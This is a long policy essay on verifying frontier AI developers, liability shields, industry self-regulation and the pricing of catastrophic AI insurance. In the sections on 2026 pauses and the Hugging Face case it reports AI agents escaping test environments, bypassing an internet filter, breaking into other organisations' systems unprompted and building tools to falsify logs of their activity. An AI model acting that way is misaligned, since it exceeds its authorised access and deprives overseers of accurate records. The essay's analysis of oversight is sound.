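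Under California's SB 813, a verifier may accept market-rate fees from the company it assesses, but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the result. This rules out a bonus for passing, but a developer unhappy with its result can still hire a different verifier the next year. The state's AB 1405 adds protection for auditors' employees who report wrongdoing. That could matter more, because an inspector whose boss tells her to overlook a failed test would know about it long before the state did.

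The legislature also appears to have weakened one of the protections in AB 1405. An earlier version would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company within 12 months of auditing it. The summary of the final act in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) mentions a ban only while the auditor is taking part in the audit, and a general rule against relationships that could impair independence. An auditor who hopes for a well-paid job at a frontier lab after auditing it might still hesitate to fail it.

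The state could discourage lenient verification more directly by assigning each developer a verifier and paying the verifier from fees it collects itself, or by making developers keep the same verifier for several years. It could also require verifiers to publish their reviews. Anthropic's proposed framework would have outside evaluators publish a review of the developer's risk report, saying whether they disagreed with its main claims and whether the developer had left important information out of the public version. The developer would still hire the evaluator, but other experts could see lenient work and criticise it.

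### Can government supervise the verifiers?

Weil's second objection is that a government able to supervise private verifiers would have much less need for them. To catch a lenient verifier, a public body must be able to question the verifier's technical judgments and resist pressure from powerful companies.

Checking someone else's work is often easier than doing it all yourself. Tax authorities, for example, closely examine only a small share of returns. A regulator could similarly retest one in ten certified models and compare its findings with the verifier's. This would save it a great deal of work if it oversaw thousands of consumer chatbots. But there are only about five leading frontier developers, so an agency able to retest their models properly might as well examine all of them itself.

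The federal draft would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation $100 million a year. If the center spent half of that on specialists costing $400,000 each, it could employ 125 of them, or 25 for each of five developers. That seems like enough people for serious supervision, but the pay might not attract specialists whom the developers would pay far more. Private verifiers could offer higher salaries and hire faster. They seem most useful as extra staff under a regulator that can do some of the testing itself, rather than as a substitute for one.

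Weil would put insurers in the verifier's place. An insurer could employ the same specialists or pay an independent firm to do the tests, but would lose its own money if the tests missed something. It would also cover the developer as a whole, and reassess it after a new frontier training run or a decision to release a model's weights, the numbers needed to run it. CSIS answers that insurers can also do this alongside IVOs, by relying on a verifier's report when they write a policy.

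That answer is reasonable if the insurer can reject a verifier it doesn't trust, since the verifier then has to satisfy someone who pays for its mistakes. This check is missing if no insurer sells the policy, and it is weaker for the worst disasters. Weil concedes that an insurer facing a loss far beyond its own funds has no more at stake than a paid auditor. He would make insurers disclose their risk assessments and hold them liable for false ones, with public oversight of the risks that the premium leaves out. A legislature could impose the same duties on verifiers, so his choice between insurers and verifiers matters less for the most extreme catastrophes.

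### How a liability shield affects insurance

Any law that reduces developers' liability also reduces the amount they have to insure. The effect could be large under a bill like Ohio's. Suppose a developer expects to owe an average of $20 million a year for cyberattacks that criminals carry out with its models. A new safeguard would cost $5 million a year and prevent half of those attacks, saving $10 million in damages. A developer or insurer that had to pay the damages would have good reason to buy the safeguard.

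Now suppose verification defeats nine out of ten claims. The expected damages fall to $2 million a year, and the safeguard would save only $1 million. Neither the developer nor its insurer would pay $5 million for it unless the verifier made it a condition of the certificate. The attacks would do as much harm as before, but the hospitals and their own insurers would bear most of the cost. Weil likewise says that a shield replaces a broad incentive to reduce risk with a narrow incentive to do whatever earns the shield.

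Ohio's exceptions make this worse for liability insurance. The claims that survive the presumption would involve intentional misconduct, misrepresentation or concealment, and liability insurers commonly refuse to cover deliberate wrongdoing. A verified developer might therefore have little liability left that an insurer would be willing to cover. CSIS recommends building an AI insurance market and calls Ohio's bill the model for a mature IVO law, but doesn't address this tension.

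A shield might persuade some insurers to offer higher limits, because they dislike unpredictable awards and it would make clear which claims can succeed. CSIS cites the SAFETY Act of 2002, which gives legal protection to government-vetted antiterrorism products. A shield also takes less away from victims if the law already gives them little, as it may for harm done by criminals using AI. But it would trade one weak protection for another, and a legislature would not know how much it was giving up, because courts have yet to decide what a frontier developer owes after a catastrophe.

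A legislature that wanted both verification and insurance could require verified developers to carry a large policy and protect them only from damages above its limit. The insurer would still have reason to inspect, and victims would have some money to claim. Or the legislature could follow California's final act and treat verification as evidence, which leaves almost all of the liability in place. CSIS suggests that California's elected insurance commissioner could also encourage insurers to offer lower premiums, or to restore cover they had excluded, for systems that an approved verifier has checked. This would do more for businesses that deploy AI than for frontier developers, who can buy little catastrophe cover at any premium.

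### Whether verifiers would outlast the interim

CSIS expects licensed verifiers to be permanent, rather than a stopgap until insurers know enough to inspect developers themselves. It argues that a company will always know more about its AI than its insurer does, just as a building's owner knows more about the wiring than the fire insurer does. Underwriters Laboratories is more than 130 years old and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety more than 65, and both kept operating after their insurance markets matured.

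These examples are good evidence that inspection lasts, but weaker evidence for the particular kind of inspector CSIS recommends. Insurers helped found both institutions. Manufacturers now pay Underwriters Laboratories for its tests, and Weil thinks this works because the people who buy a toaster are mostly the people it could burn. Frontier AI lacks that safeguard, since a catastrophe could harm many people who aren't customers. If catastrophe insurance develops, it might be better to keep the verifiers but have insurers choose and pay them.

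The University of Connecticut will evaluate the state's pilot and must recommend whether to make it permanent and whether to recognise verifiers licensed elsewhere. Virginia has also ordered a study of the approach. But if Connecticut's pilot mostly attracts makers of ordinary business and consumer products, a favourable result would be little evidence of how a verifier behaves when one of its three biggest clients fails a test for biological weapons.

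## The case for relying on the companies' own commitments

For people who expect dangerous AI systems within a few years, the main attraction of self-regulation is its speed. A developer can stop a training run on the day it finds a problem, whereas Illinois won't require audits of frontier developers until 2028. Developers can also let outsiders in quickly. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give independent evaluators the same access as an employee. Thirty-three days later, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six people from the nonprofit METR had office space and company computers at Anthropic.

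Self-regulation also leaves the checking to people who already understand the models. A government inspector would have to learn how a company trains its systems, mostly from the engineers being inspected. Developers also share a reputation, so each has some reason to care about the others' conduct. They should all fear the kind of disaster Trout calls an "AI Three Mile Island".

### How nuclear operators inspect one another

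By December 1979, nine months after the accident at Three Mile Island, the utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Devanney, a blogger on nuclear power, points out that no law or executive order required them to. The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) already licensed and inspected their plants. The NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* calls the industry's step unusual, because the utilities gave an institute they oversaw ample authority to press any one of them to change.

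About every two years, the institute sends a team to each plant for roughly two weeks. Some team members work at other plants, so they know where a tired crew is likely to cut corners. The team watches shifts in the control room, follows maintenance jobs and interviews staff. It then compares what it saw with written performance objectives, which the utilities helped develop and agreed to meet. The institute rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5.

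The institute keeps the ratings from the public, which may make staff more willing to admit mistakes. But the utilities' chief executives meet privately each year and learn each other's ratings. An executive whose plant rated badly has to face colleagues whose plants might close if his has an accident. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, a study of the industry after the accident, describes an extraordinary change in safety standards and a surprising success for self-regulation. The NRC also tightened its rules after 1979, however, so the institute can't take all the credit.

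Insurance gave the ratings more force. Three Mile Island's owner had $300 million of property insurance but faced a cleanup bill of about $1 billion. The utilities responded by forming the mutual that insures only the institute's members. Because they would be paying for one another's accidents, the mutual came to use the institute's ratings in setting premiums.

The threat of losing cover probably matters more than the price. Suppose the best rating saves a plant $300,000 a year, and each day out of service costs it $1 million. A week of repairs would then cost $7 million, so the discount wouldn't persuade a manager who wanted to postpone them. But a utility can't ignore the threat of losing cover, and Devanney says it would be nearly impossible to insure an American plant whose owner had left the institute.

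The institute also had a regulator behind it. The utility that ignored its warnings ran Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant the institute had criticised for years. The utility's top two executives lost their jobs in 1988, after the NRC had shut the plant down in March 1987 because operators were sleeping on duty. Pressure from other utilities hadn't been enough until the shutdown.

Another difference from AI is that the utilities barely competed with one another. In the 1980s most of them sold electricity in their own territories at prices that state officials approved, so a utility lost little by showing a neighbour how it ran its reactor. Frontier developers compete fiercely and have much more to lose by letting one another see how they work.

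### Anthropic's promise to pause

Before 2026 the developers' most important promises were in their safety frameworks, documents in which a company says how it will test its models and what it will do if they prove dangerous. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Anthropic promised to test each model for abilities such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and not to release a model that was too risky until it had adequate safeguards. Other leading companies then wrote their own frameworks.

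Anthropic had already changed one of its promises before it came due. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that the company promised in 2023 to define its fourth safety level by the time it had a model at the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections, but without the detailed warning-sign tests it had promised for the fourth. Anthropic replied that a 2024 revision had replaced the original policy, and that its current policy specified which capabilities would put a model at the fourth level.

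The February 2026 change was much bigger. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. It would instead publish plans for improving safety and regular reports on its models' risks.

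A serious argument for this is that if the most careful company stops and the others carry on, the world may be no safer, and the careful company loses its influence over how the technology develops. But the new policy allows Anthropic to keep going in a close race, where pausing would set it back more than if it had a large lead.

Anthropic drew some criticism for changing the policy, but nobody outside the company could have held it to the old one. Outsiders can at least examine the new risk reports. METR (2026) reviewed the February report's section on models that automate AI research, then published an updated review and said it expected Anthropic to revise the public report to match. Reviewers like METR can get a report corrected, but they have no power to stop a release.

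### The pauses between July and September

Both companies did pause some of their work that summer, after their models had broken into other organisations' systems. Rosanes notes in *OpenAI's rogue AI agents expose a gap in cyber coverage* that in May METR had documented 44 incidents of misbehaviour by agents from the major developers, including escapes from test environments. Duball cites a New York Times report in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that OpenAI ignored employees' security concerns months before July, while executives pressed for faster testing. About 700 of OpenAI's agents later took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

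OpenAI first restricted its work on August 7, when it said it could not rule out that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, would reach the "critical" level of danger in its safety framework. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls (*OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*, Reuters, August 2026). On August 18 it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. Axios reported that the pause applied to training meant to prepare models for release (*OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, Axios, August 2026). OpenAI also delayed its largest planned training run until August 28.

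The pause probably cost OpenAI little money in the short term, because the company stopped only some training and customers kept paying for its existing models. Stopping all sales for two weeks would have cost it about $1.5 billion, at its reported annualized revenue of $40 billion. It began releasing Astra on September 3, six days after restarting the large run. Its main loss was a possible delay to later models, which is hard to estimate from outside.

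Outsiders could check what had gone wrong more easily than whether OpenAI had fixed it. METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, published a 91-page investigation of the attack, and METR took no payment for its work. But the public had to rely on OpenAI to say when training had stopped and whether the new controls were good enough to resume it.

Anthropic's pause followed a similar discovery. On July 30 it disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, some as early as April. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), it said it had halted external cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. METR is investigating these incidents too, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic deserves some credit for pausing, because it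 had given up its pledge to do so six months earlier.

In September, OpenAI went further and said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, which means it would stop them from using other software even in tests. The Press Trust of India (September 2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, traced the decision to September 20, when an agent in training got around a filter on its internet access and questioned an outside chatbot. The Associated Press (September 2026) instead linked it to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. OpenAI would decide for itself when it was confident enough in its additional safeguards to resume training.

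The best example of a company acting before a model reached the public came later that month. OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because in internal tests it did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, Reuters, September 2026). OpenAI gave up a product launch, though it still had GPT-6 Astra to sell. No outside body had ordered the tests or could have blocked the release, and the public learned of the decision from a newspaper.

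### Evaluators inside the companies

On September 12 Amodei promised "ongoing, employee-like access" for outside evaluators, and Sam Altman said the same day that OpenAI would match him. The promise followed the summer's break-ins and the departure of Anthropic researchers who had spoken publicly about the dangers. Amodei wanted the evaluators to report incidents, examine how the company trained its models and verify that it kept its safety commitments. He compared them to the officials that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

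Altman's quick reply shows the kind of peer pressure that the nuclear institute relies on. Agreeing on terms was harder. Reuters reported in October that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. That month, OpenAI fired three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were actually fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, but OpenAI disputes this.

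OpenAI signed its first agreements on November 16, with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, calls the four organizations credible choices but says the terms fall short of Altman's promise. The table compares METR's position at Anthropic with Apollo's at OpenAI, using the terms that Reuters and Mowshowitz report.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
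|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people |
| Duration | Ongoing, according to Amodei's pledge | Four months |
| Access | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems at first |
| Limits on access | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Whatever each evaluation needs |
| Publication | Anthropic can't veto findings but can require narrow redactions | OpenAI may ask to redact confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

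In both cases the evaluators may say publicly how redactions affect their work, which is useful because a company that removes half the evidence from a report will at least have to explain why. Apollo also can't publish what an employee says in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer told Apollo that a manager had ignored a warning, but OpenAI declined to confirm it and no document proved it, Apollo could report only that OpenAI had declined.

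METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, and it has preliminarily agreed to test the systems that monitor the company's models. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz says this looks a lot like contract work. It may well make the models safer, but it isn't much of an outside check.

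Other evaluators at Anthropic have less freedom than METR. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and at its level of access it needs approval to publish. Anthropic is paying another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, and the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that nobody should evaluate a developer they do other significant business with. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence among its requirements for evaluators and says they shouldn't own shares in the company.

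These arrangements are cheap for a frontier developer. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. For Anthropic, that comes to $200 million a year, or 0.3 percent of its annualized revenue, and evaluators would presumably get only part of it. The bigger risk for the developer is that an evaluator finds something embarrassing and publishes it.

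Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and strong social ties to the companies, and because Anthropic can take back any authority it grants. He wrote in September, before Anthropic agreed not to veto METR's findings, so the terms are now better than he had reason to expect. His last objection still stands, since Anthropic can tell METR to leave, which a bank can't do with its government supervisor. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds that such work may achieve little if the findings have little influence on decisions about development.

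### The White House accord

On September 29, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to monitor its models for dangerous abilities, keep them from breaking into other systems, and have an internal team check that those controls work. An external auditor or evaluator would also check the controls, and an independent committee of the board would receive reports from both.

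The immediate cause was again the summer's incidents, together with growing calls to slow development. The companies gave up very little, because the accord has no means of enforcement. Trump called it "morally binding". Duball describes it as a stopgap in place of federal legislation, which Trump opposes.

An external auditor would be a real addition for a company that currently does most of its own testing, but the companies have wide discretion in choosing one. Kumari, in *US AI accord*, points out that the accord names no common auditor or testing method, though the signatories will meet regularly to set standards. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to audit or what independence requires. Desai's firm sells this kind of assessment and would benefit from stricter rules, but the objection is sound. A developer could keep its commitment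 by hiring a team to attack its models for six months, or just by paying a friendly consultant to read its policies.

The companies have since accepted some deadlines. At a meeting on December 3, they agreed to form the internal team and hire an auditor by December 31, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They committed to having minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027, and "will aim" to have the board committee meet by the same date. A company could therefore hire its auditor a month before settling the standards for the controls the auditor is supposed to check.

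The government could still act against a company that broke its commitments. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) co-leads the task force on the accord. The FTC can sue companies that deceive consumers, and has sued firms that broke their own published privacy policies. A developer that falsely claimed to have an independent auditor might face a similar case. It would be much harder to sue a developer that had hired a bad auditor, or had aimed to convene a committee and failed.

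### Restraint at the companies' discretion

On a favourable reading, the companies restrained themselves in 2026 when no law required it. They interrupted training, held back a finished model and let critics into their offices, all within about four months, which is faster than a legislature would have acted. OpenAI also seems to have become quicker to act. In August it paused some training after its agents had attacked another company. In September it called a much broader halt after an agent merely questioned a chatbot, if the Press Trust of India has the cause right.

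On the less favourable reading, the companies acted late and on their own terms. METR had published its 44 incidents in May, and OpenAI's staff had raised concerns before the attack, but the companies paused training only after models had broken into real systems. The shelved release is an exception, since OpenAI acted on a test result before customers had the model. It did so two months after the Hugging Face attack, though, when it was under public scrutiny. The nuclear utilities also waited for an accident, but their industry survived it. An AI developer might not get a smaller accident to learn from before its model helps someone start a pandemic.

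It is also hard to find a promise that made a company act against its commercial interest. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause before the pledge had forced it to stop. Perhaps the closest case is OpenAI's framework, which led it to restrict work on Astra, but OpenAI judged the model's danger itself and released it within a month. The pauses may even have been good business. OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic, which is preparing to sell shares to the public, has had to warn investors about unpredictable legal claims. Carrying on as if nothing had happened would not have reassured customers and investors.

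A company's commitments would face a harder test if, a week before a rival's launch, it found a danger nobody else knew about. OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that it might sometimes hold back even then. But one decision by one company is weak evidence of what five competitors would do, or of what OpenAI would do if it were losing customers.

The nuclear utilities had less choice after joining their institute, because they could lose their insurance if they shut out the inspectors. If Anthropic ended access for METR's six evaluators, it would lose some public trust but could continue training without anyone's permission. An insurer could change this by making evaluators' access a condition of cover, but only if the developer needed the cover.

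## Whether catastrophic AI losses can be priced

Before an insurer can make evaluators' access a condition of cover, it has to price that cover, which means estimating how often losses will happen and how large they will be. Nobody has claims records for a pandemic started with a model's help. Old claims can also mislead. Tracey-Lee Kus of the broker Aon points out in Insurance Times that cyber insurers base prices on past claims and work in 12-month cycles. A frontier developer can release several new models in that time.

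### Berliner's nine criteria

Insurers often judge a new risk by nine criteria from Baruch Berliner's 1982 book *Limits of Insurability of Risks*. The Geneva Association (2025) applied them to ordinary businesses' use of generative AI, which produces content such as text, images and code.

| Criterion | What insurers need | The Geneva Association's view of generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness | Losses happen by chance, in a fairly predictable way | Hard to judge unless someone systematically checks the AI's output |
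| Maximum possible loss | The insurer could survive the worst case | Bad code or a long-running failure could disrupt many businesses |
| Average loss | Moderate | Likely to be high, because of fines and damaged reputations |
| Loss frequency | Enough losses to learn from | Too little data now, but probably enough in the medium term |
| Information asymmetry | The customer doesn't know much more than the insurer | Insurers struggle to check how businesses manage their AI |
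| Adequate premiums | Enough to pay claims, but still affordable | Extra charges for uncertainty may be too much for small firms |
| Acceptable limits | High enough to be worth buying | Insurers may hesitate to offer high limits |
| Public policy | Cover doesn't conflict with social values | Cover for harmful or biased content might |
| Legal permissibility | The law is clear and allows the cover | Copyright, liability and AI law are all changing |

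*Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025), which summarizes the same research, names the maximum possible loss, the average loss and information asymmetry as the worst problems. CSIS cites the assessment but lists loss frequency instead of average loss among the criteria that generative AI fails.

The Geneva Association calls its ratings subjective, and it did not assess catastrophes caused by frontier models. Several of the ratings would be worse for those catastrophes. Business errors will give insurers plenty of claims to study, but catastrophes will hopefully be too rare to do the same. Losses would also be less random, because terrorists look for the weakest safeguard. The information gap is widest for unreleased models. The Geneva Association found that even among ordinary businesses, those that had suffered severe AI failures were keener to buy cover, which suggests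 adverse selection.

A policy limit caps what an insurer can lose on any one customer, even though a pandemic could cost trillions of dollars. The limit doesn't help if thousands of policyholders claim at once.

### When one model fails for everyone

Suppose 1,000 firms each have a 1 percent chance per year of losing $10 million through an AI failure. Their insurer should expect ten losses a year, or $100 million. If the failures are independent, about $190 million will cover the losses in 199 years out of 200, which is the standard European regulators use to decide how much capital an insurer must hold.

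Now suppose all 1,000 firms rely on the same model, which has a 1 percent chance per year of failing for all of them at once. The expected loss is still $100 million a year. But the insurer will pay nothing in most years and $10 billion in a year when the model fails, so it needs $10 billion to meet the same standard.

If investors want a 10 percent yearly return for putting that money at risk, the insurer has to collect about $1 billion a year in premiums. Of this, $100 million pays for expected claims, and $900 million goes to the investors who supply the $9 billion that premiums don't cover. Each firm pays $1 million a year for $10 million of cover. If failures were independent, it would pay about $108,000, even though its own chance of a loss would be the same.

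The higher premium is 10 percent of the limit, the top of the range insurers quoted to Trout for frontier AI. An insurer could therefore ask for a very high premium without believing a disaster is likely.

Using several models instead of one helps, but not enough. If a third of the firms used each of three models, and the models failed independently, the insurer would need about $3.3 billion. This is a third of what it needed when every firm used the same model, but still more than 17 times what it needed when the firms failed independently. The three-model case is closer to the real market, where three companies supply the models for most business deployments. But the models may not fail independently, because a trick that defeats one company's safeguards sometimes works on another's, so the insurer could need more.

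Insurers saw a milder version in 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world. Trout cites estimates of $400 million to $1.5 billion in insured losses. Early reports suggested that cyber premiums hardly rose afterwards.

People in the industry disagree about how much worse AI could make this. The insurer Chubb warns that AI makes mass harm more likely, as opposed to isolated claims. CSIS compares the danger with terrorism and pandemics. But in Insurance Journal's *Mythos Myths* (2026), the chief executive of the reinsurer Everest dismisses the fear that hackers could use AI to bring down a service like Microsoft's Azure cloud as "way, way, way out of the tail", meaning far less likely than the extreme events insurers normally plan for. An insurer that agreed with him could charge close to the low price suited to independent losses, and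 would look very profitable until such an attack happened.

*Insurance of Agentic AI* (Zhu, 2026) recommends that insurers track which model suppliers their customers depend on, and put a separate cap on what they pay for AI losses. A cap would make the cover easier to price, but policyholders would bear any losses above it.

Policies for frontier developers themselves are hard to price for a different reason. There are only about five such companies, so an insurer can't average out a 1-in-1,000 event across them. The price depends almost entirely on how likely the insurer thinks the event is.

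### Pricing without past claims

When insurers lack useful claims data, they can build a causal model, which estimates losses from the chain of events that would cause them. For hurricanes, they simulate thousands of storms, work out which buildings each one would hit, and add up the damage. Trout notes that such models are expensive and speculative. According to Zhu, cyber insurers relied on scenarios and catastrophe models before they had many claims to study.

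*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) adapts this approach to AI. Researchers first write out the scenarios that could lead to harm. They then assign numbers to the likelihood and severity of each step, asking experts where there is no data.

Suppose an underwriter wants to know how often criminals using a developer's model will do at least $2 billion of damage. She estimates that 20 capable groups a year will try to use it for a major cyberattack, and that 1 in 10 of them will get past the safeguards. Of those, 1 in 20 will carry out an attack they couldn't have managed without the model, and 1 in 10 of these attacks will do at least $2 billion of damage. Multiplying the four numbers gives 0.01 a year, or an average of one such attack per century. A $2 billion policy would cost the insurer $20 million a year in expected claims, before its expenses and the return on its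 capital.

Each of her four numbers could easily be off by a factor of three. If all four errors went the same way, the right figure could be as low as $250,000 or as high as $1.6 billion. Unrelated errors partly cancel out, so a more reasonable range is $2.2 million to $180 million, which still spans a factor of about 80.

She may also have left out a scenario. Tomo Asaka of the Japanese insurer Tokio Marine, who contributed to the Geneva Association's study, says it is extremely hard to anticipate every possible incident with a general-purpose model, because it can respond to so many kinds of requests.

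Researchers have started to build models of this kind. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) starts with the harm that attackers would do without AI, then uses AI models' scores on hacking tests to estimate how much AI adds at each stage of an attack. The estimates go into a Bayesian network, a diagram of how the probability of each event depends on the others, and a computer draws many random samples from it to get a range of outcomes. Some estimates come from people and others from language models, so the study can compare the two.

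Much of this work is about how much AI increases the harm, but an insurer needs to know the total expected loss. If AI doubles the chance of a $2 billion attack, the expected claims on a policy covering the whole loss could rise from $2 million to $4 million, or from $50 million to $100 million, depending on how likely the attack was without AI.

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recommends Bayesian methods, which start from an expert's estimate and revise it as new test results come in. It warns that experts may give too much weight to a recent, famous failure. In the most thorough analysis it describes, the modeller draws a family of curves, each giving the probability of different amounts of harm. The spread between the curves shows how unsure the modeller is.

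That spread would be very wide for catastrophes. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which came out of a workshop on the subject, reports that researchers have become better at describing disaster scenarios but have few ways of assigning probabilities to them. They disagree about both the probabilities and how the disasters would unfold, and they mostly express their uncertainty in words. An underwriter would not find an agreed probability for an AI catastrophe like the one she might get for a Florida hurricane.

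### Four earlier risks

Trout looked at how insurers had priced the catastrophic risks of cyberattacks, pandemics, nuclear accidents and terrorism. He concludes that insurers do fairly well with "known unknowns", which they recognise but can't measure precisely, and badly with "unknown unknowns", which they haven't thought of. If he is right, insurers may be able to price AI catastrophes fairly well, because people have been warning about them for years.

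Trout looks at the specialist insurers that write the largest and most complex cyber policies. Between 2015 and 2017, only about 5 percent of these insurers paid out more in claims than they collected in premiums. Even those rarely paid out more than 130 percent of their premiums, and most recovered within a year or two. But the industry has not faced a cyber catastrophe of the size it models. A 2023 estimate put the worst insured loss expected in 250 years at $30 billion for the United States, ten times what insurers paid for NotPetya. Trout acknowledges that cyber insurers owe some of their profits to exclusions and low limits for the worst attacks.

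Life insurers came through Covid-19 fairly well. They had long used records of past epidemics to plan for years with many extra deaths, and they were fortunate that the disease mostly killed older people, who tend to have less life insurance. Insurers that covered businesses for lost income did much worse. They hadn't foreseen long lockdowns, and some that thought their policies excluded pandemics lost in court.

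Nuclear insurance is Trout's best example. A 1981 study calculated that insurers' premiums implied one serious accident per 400 reactor-years, or one every four years with 100 reactors running. A report for the government had estimated one per 20,000 reactor-years. The gap is a factor of 50, though Trout calls it two orders of magnitude. He cites a 1992 study of actual events as showing that the insurers had been closer to the truth.

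The insurers may deserve less credit than he gives them. When the Three Mile Island accident happened in 1979, American reactors had run for only several hundred reactor-years, so simply counting accidents would have given a rate of something like 1 in 400 per reactor-year. Since then, roughly 100 American reactors have run for more than 40 years without another meltdown, whereas that rate would have produced about ten. Perhaps the plants became safer, or the premiums included a large charge for uncertainty. Either way, the insurers' mistake was to charge too much, so it didn't ruin them. They have since passed less of the risk to reinsurers, which suggests growing confidence, but after inflation their maximum cover is not much higher than in 1957.

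Before September 11, 2001, American insurers usually covered terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion, more than any earlier event had cost insurers. Afterwards, many refused to cover terrorism or charged far more for it. At O'Hare Airport in Chicago, the premium for each dollar of cover rose more than 275-fold.

Terrorism doesn't seem to have been an unknown unknown, though. Terrorists had bombed the World Trade Center in 1993, and Trout himself says that American insurers had reacted little to earlier attacks costing hundreds of millions of dollars. They knew that terrorists attacked buildings, but they hadn't asked how bad an attack could be. Pandemics don't fit his categories neatly either, since life insurers were modelling them while other insurers ignored them.

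The deciding factor seems to be whether somebody at the insurer had the job of pricing the risk. In the 1990s, when people feared that computers would fail at the turn of the millennium, insurers excluded the losses and pressed customers to fix their machines. Insurers who know about a risk can therefore refuse to cover it, and the successes Trout cites in cyber and nuclear insurance also depended on limits that excluded the worst losses.

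Insurers treat AI catastrophes much as they treated terrorism before 2001. They have heard of the risk, but most of their exposure to AI is still silent and unpriced. Trout's mandate would require insurers to cover specified catastrophes, so somebody would have to study them. He also suggests requiring insurers to search for new threats, perhaps together with the government. Such a search might have identified the risk of extended lockdowns, although nearly everyone else missed it too.

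### The Hugging Face break-in as an insurance case

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone telling them to. Rosanes writes that they got onto the internet through a previously unknown flaw in a widely used software tool, found Hugging Face login details, and spent days building tools to falsify the logs of their activity.

At least two companies had costs. Hugging Face had to find out what the agents had reached and secure its systems. OpenAI had to pay for its own investigation, lost research time when it paused some of its training, and could owe damages to others.

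Hugging Face has cyber insurance, but it may not cover this incident. According to Rosanes, most current policies require either an unauthorised person or malicious code that a person has deployed. If a criminal had used AI to break in, an ordinary policy would commonly have covered it. No criminal was involved here, so the insurer could argue that neither condition was met. Hugging Face could reply that someone entered its systems without permission, and that it doesn't matter who.

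OpenAI's position is even less certain. Standard cyber policies often exclude harm that a customer's own AI does to others, or don't mention it. A liability policy might pay if OpenAI were legally responsible, but Rosanes knows of no wording that specifies who is liable when an agent acts outside its instructions. A policy would also have to define an event. If OpenAI bore the first $250,000 of each event, its share of the loss could be much larger if an attack by 700 agents counted as 700 events instead of one. Rosanes reports no public sign of a claim by either company.

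The break-in mainly helps an underwriter decide what to ask a developer, such as which safeguards the developer switches off during tests and how it keeps agents off the internet. She would also want the logs stored where agents can't change them, because otherwise nobody could establish afterwards what happened.

The incident also gives her a reason to raise her estimates. Suppose that in early 2026 she expected each developer to have a serious break-in of this kind once every 20 years, and gave that guess as much weight as 20 years of records. During the year, two of the five leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, had one. The five developers' records for the year add two break-ins and five years to her starting guess, making three break-ins in 25 years, so her estimate for each developer rises from 5 percent a year to 12 percent.

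For a catastrophe policy, she also needs to know what share of break-ins would do $2 billion of damage. If she had guessed 1 in 100, two break-ins that did much less damage would barely change that figure, so the more important of her two numbers would still be a guess. Her estimate of the chance of a catastrophe would rise from 1 in 2,000 per year to about 1 in 850, and expected annual claims on a $2 billion policy would rise from $1 million to about $2.4 million.

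### Models that insurers can't test

Underwriters could improve some of their guesses by testing the models, but developers don't always let outsiders use the most capable ones. Anthropic, for example, initially released Mythos only to selected partners. Gallagher Re, the reinsurance broker, argues that insurers need to know how models behave in practice. Risk & Insurance's *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market* reports the broker's conclusion that insurers will be pricing "uncertainty rather than risk" if independent evaluators can't test restricted models.

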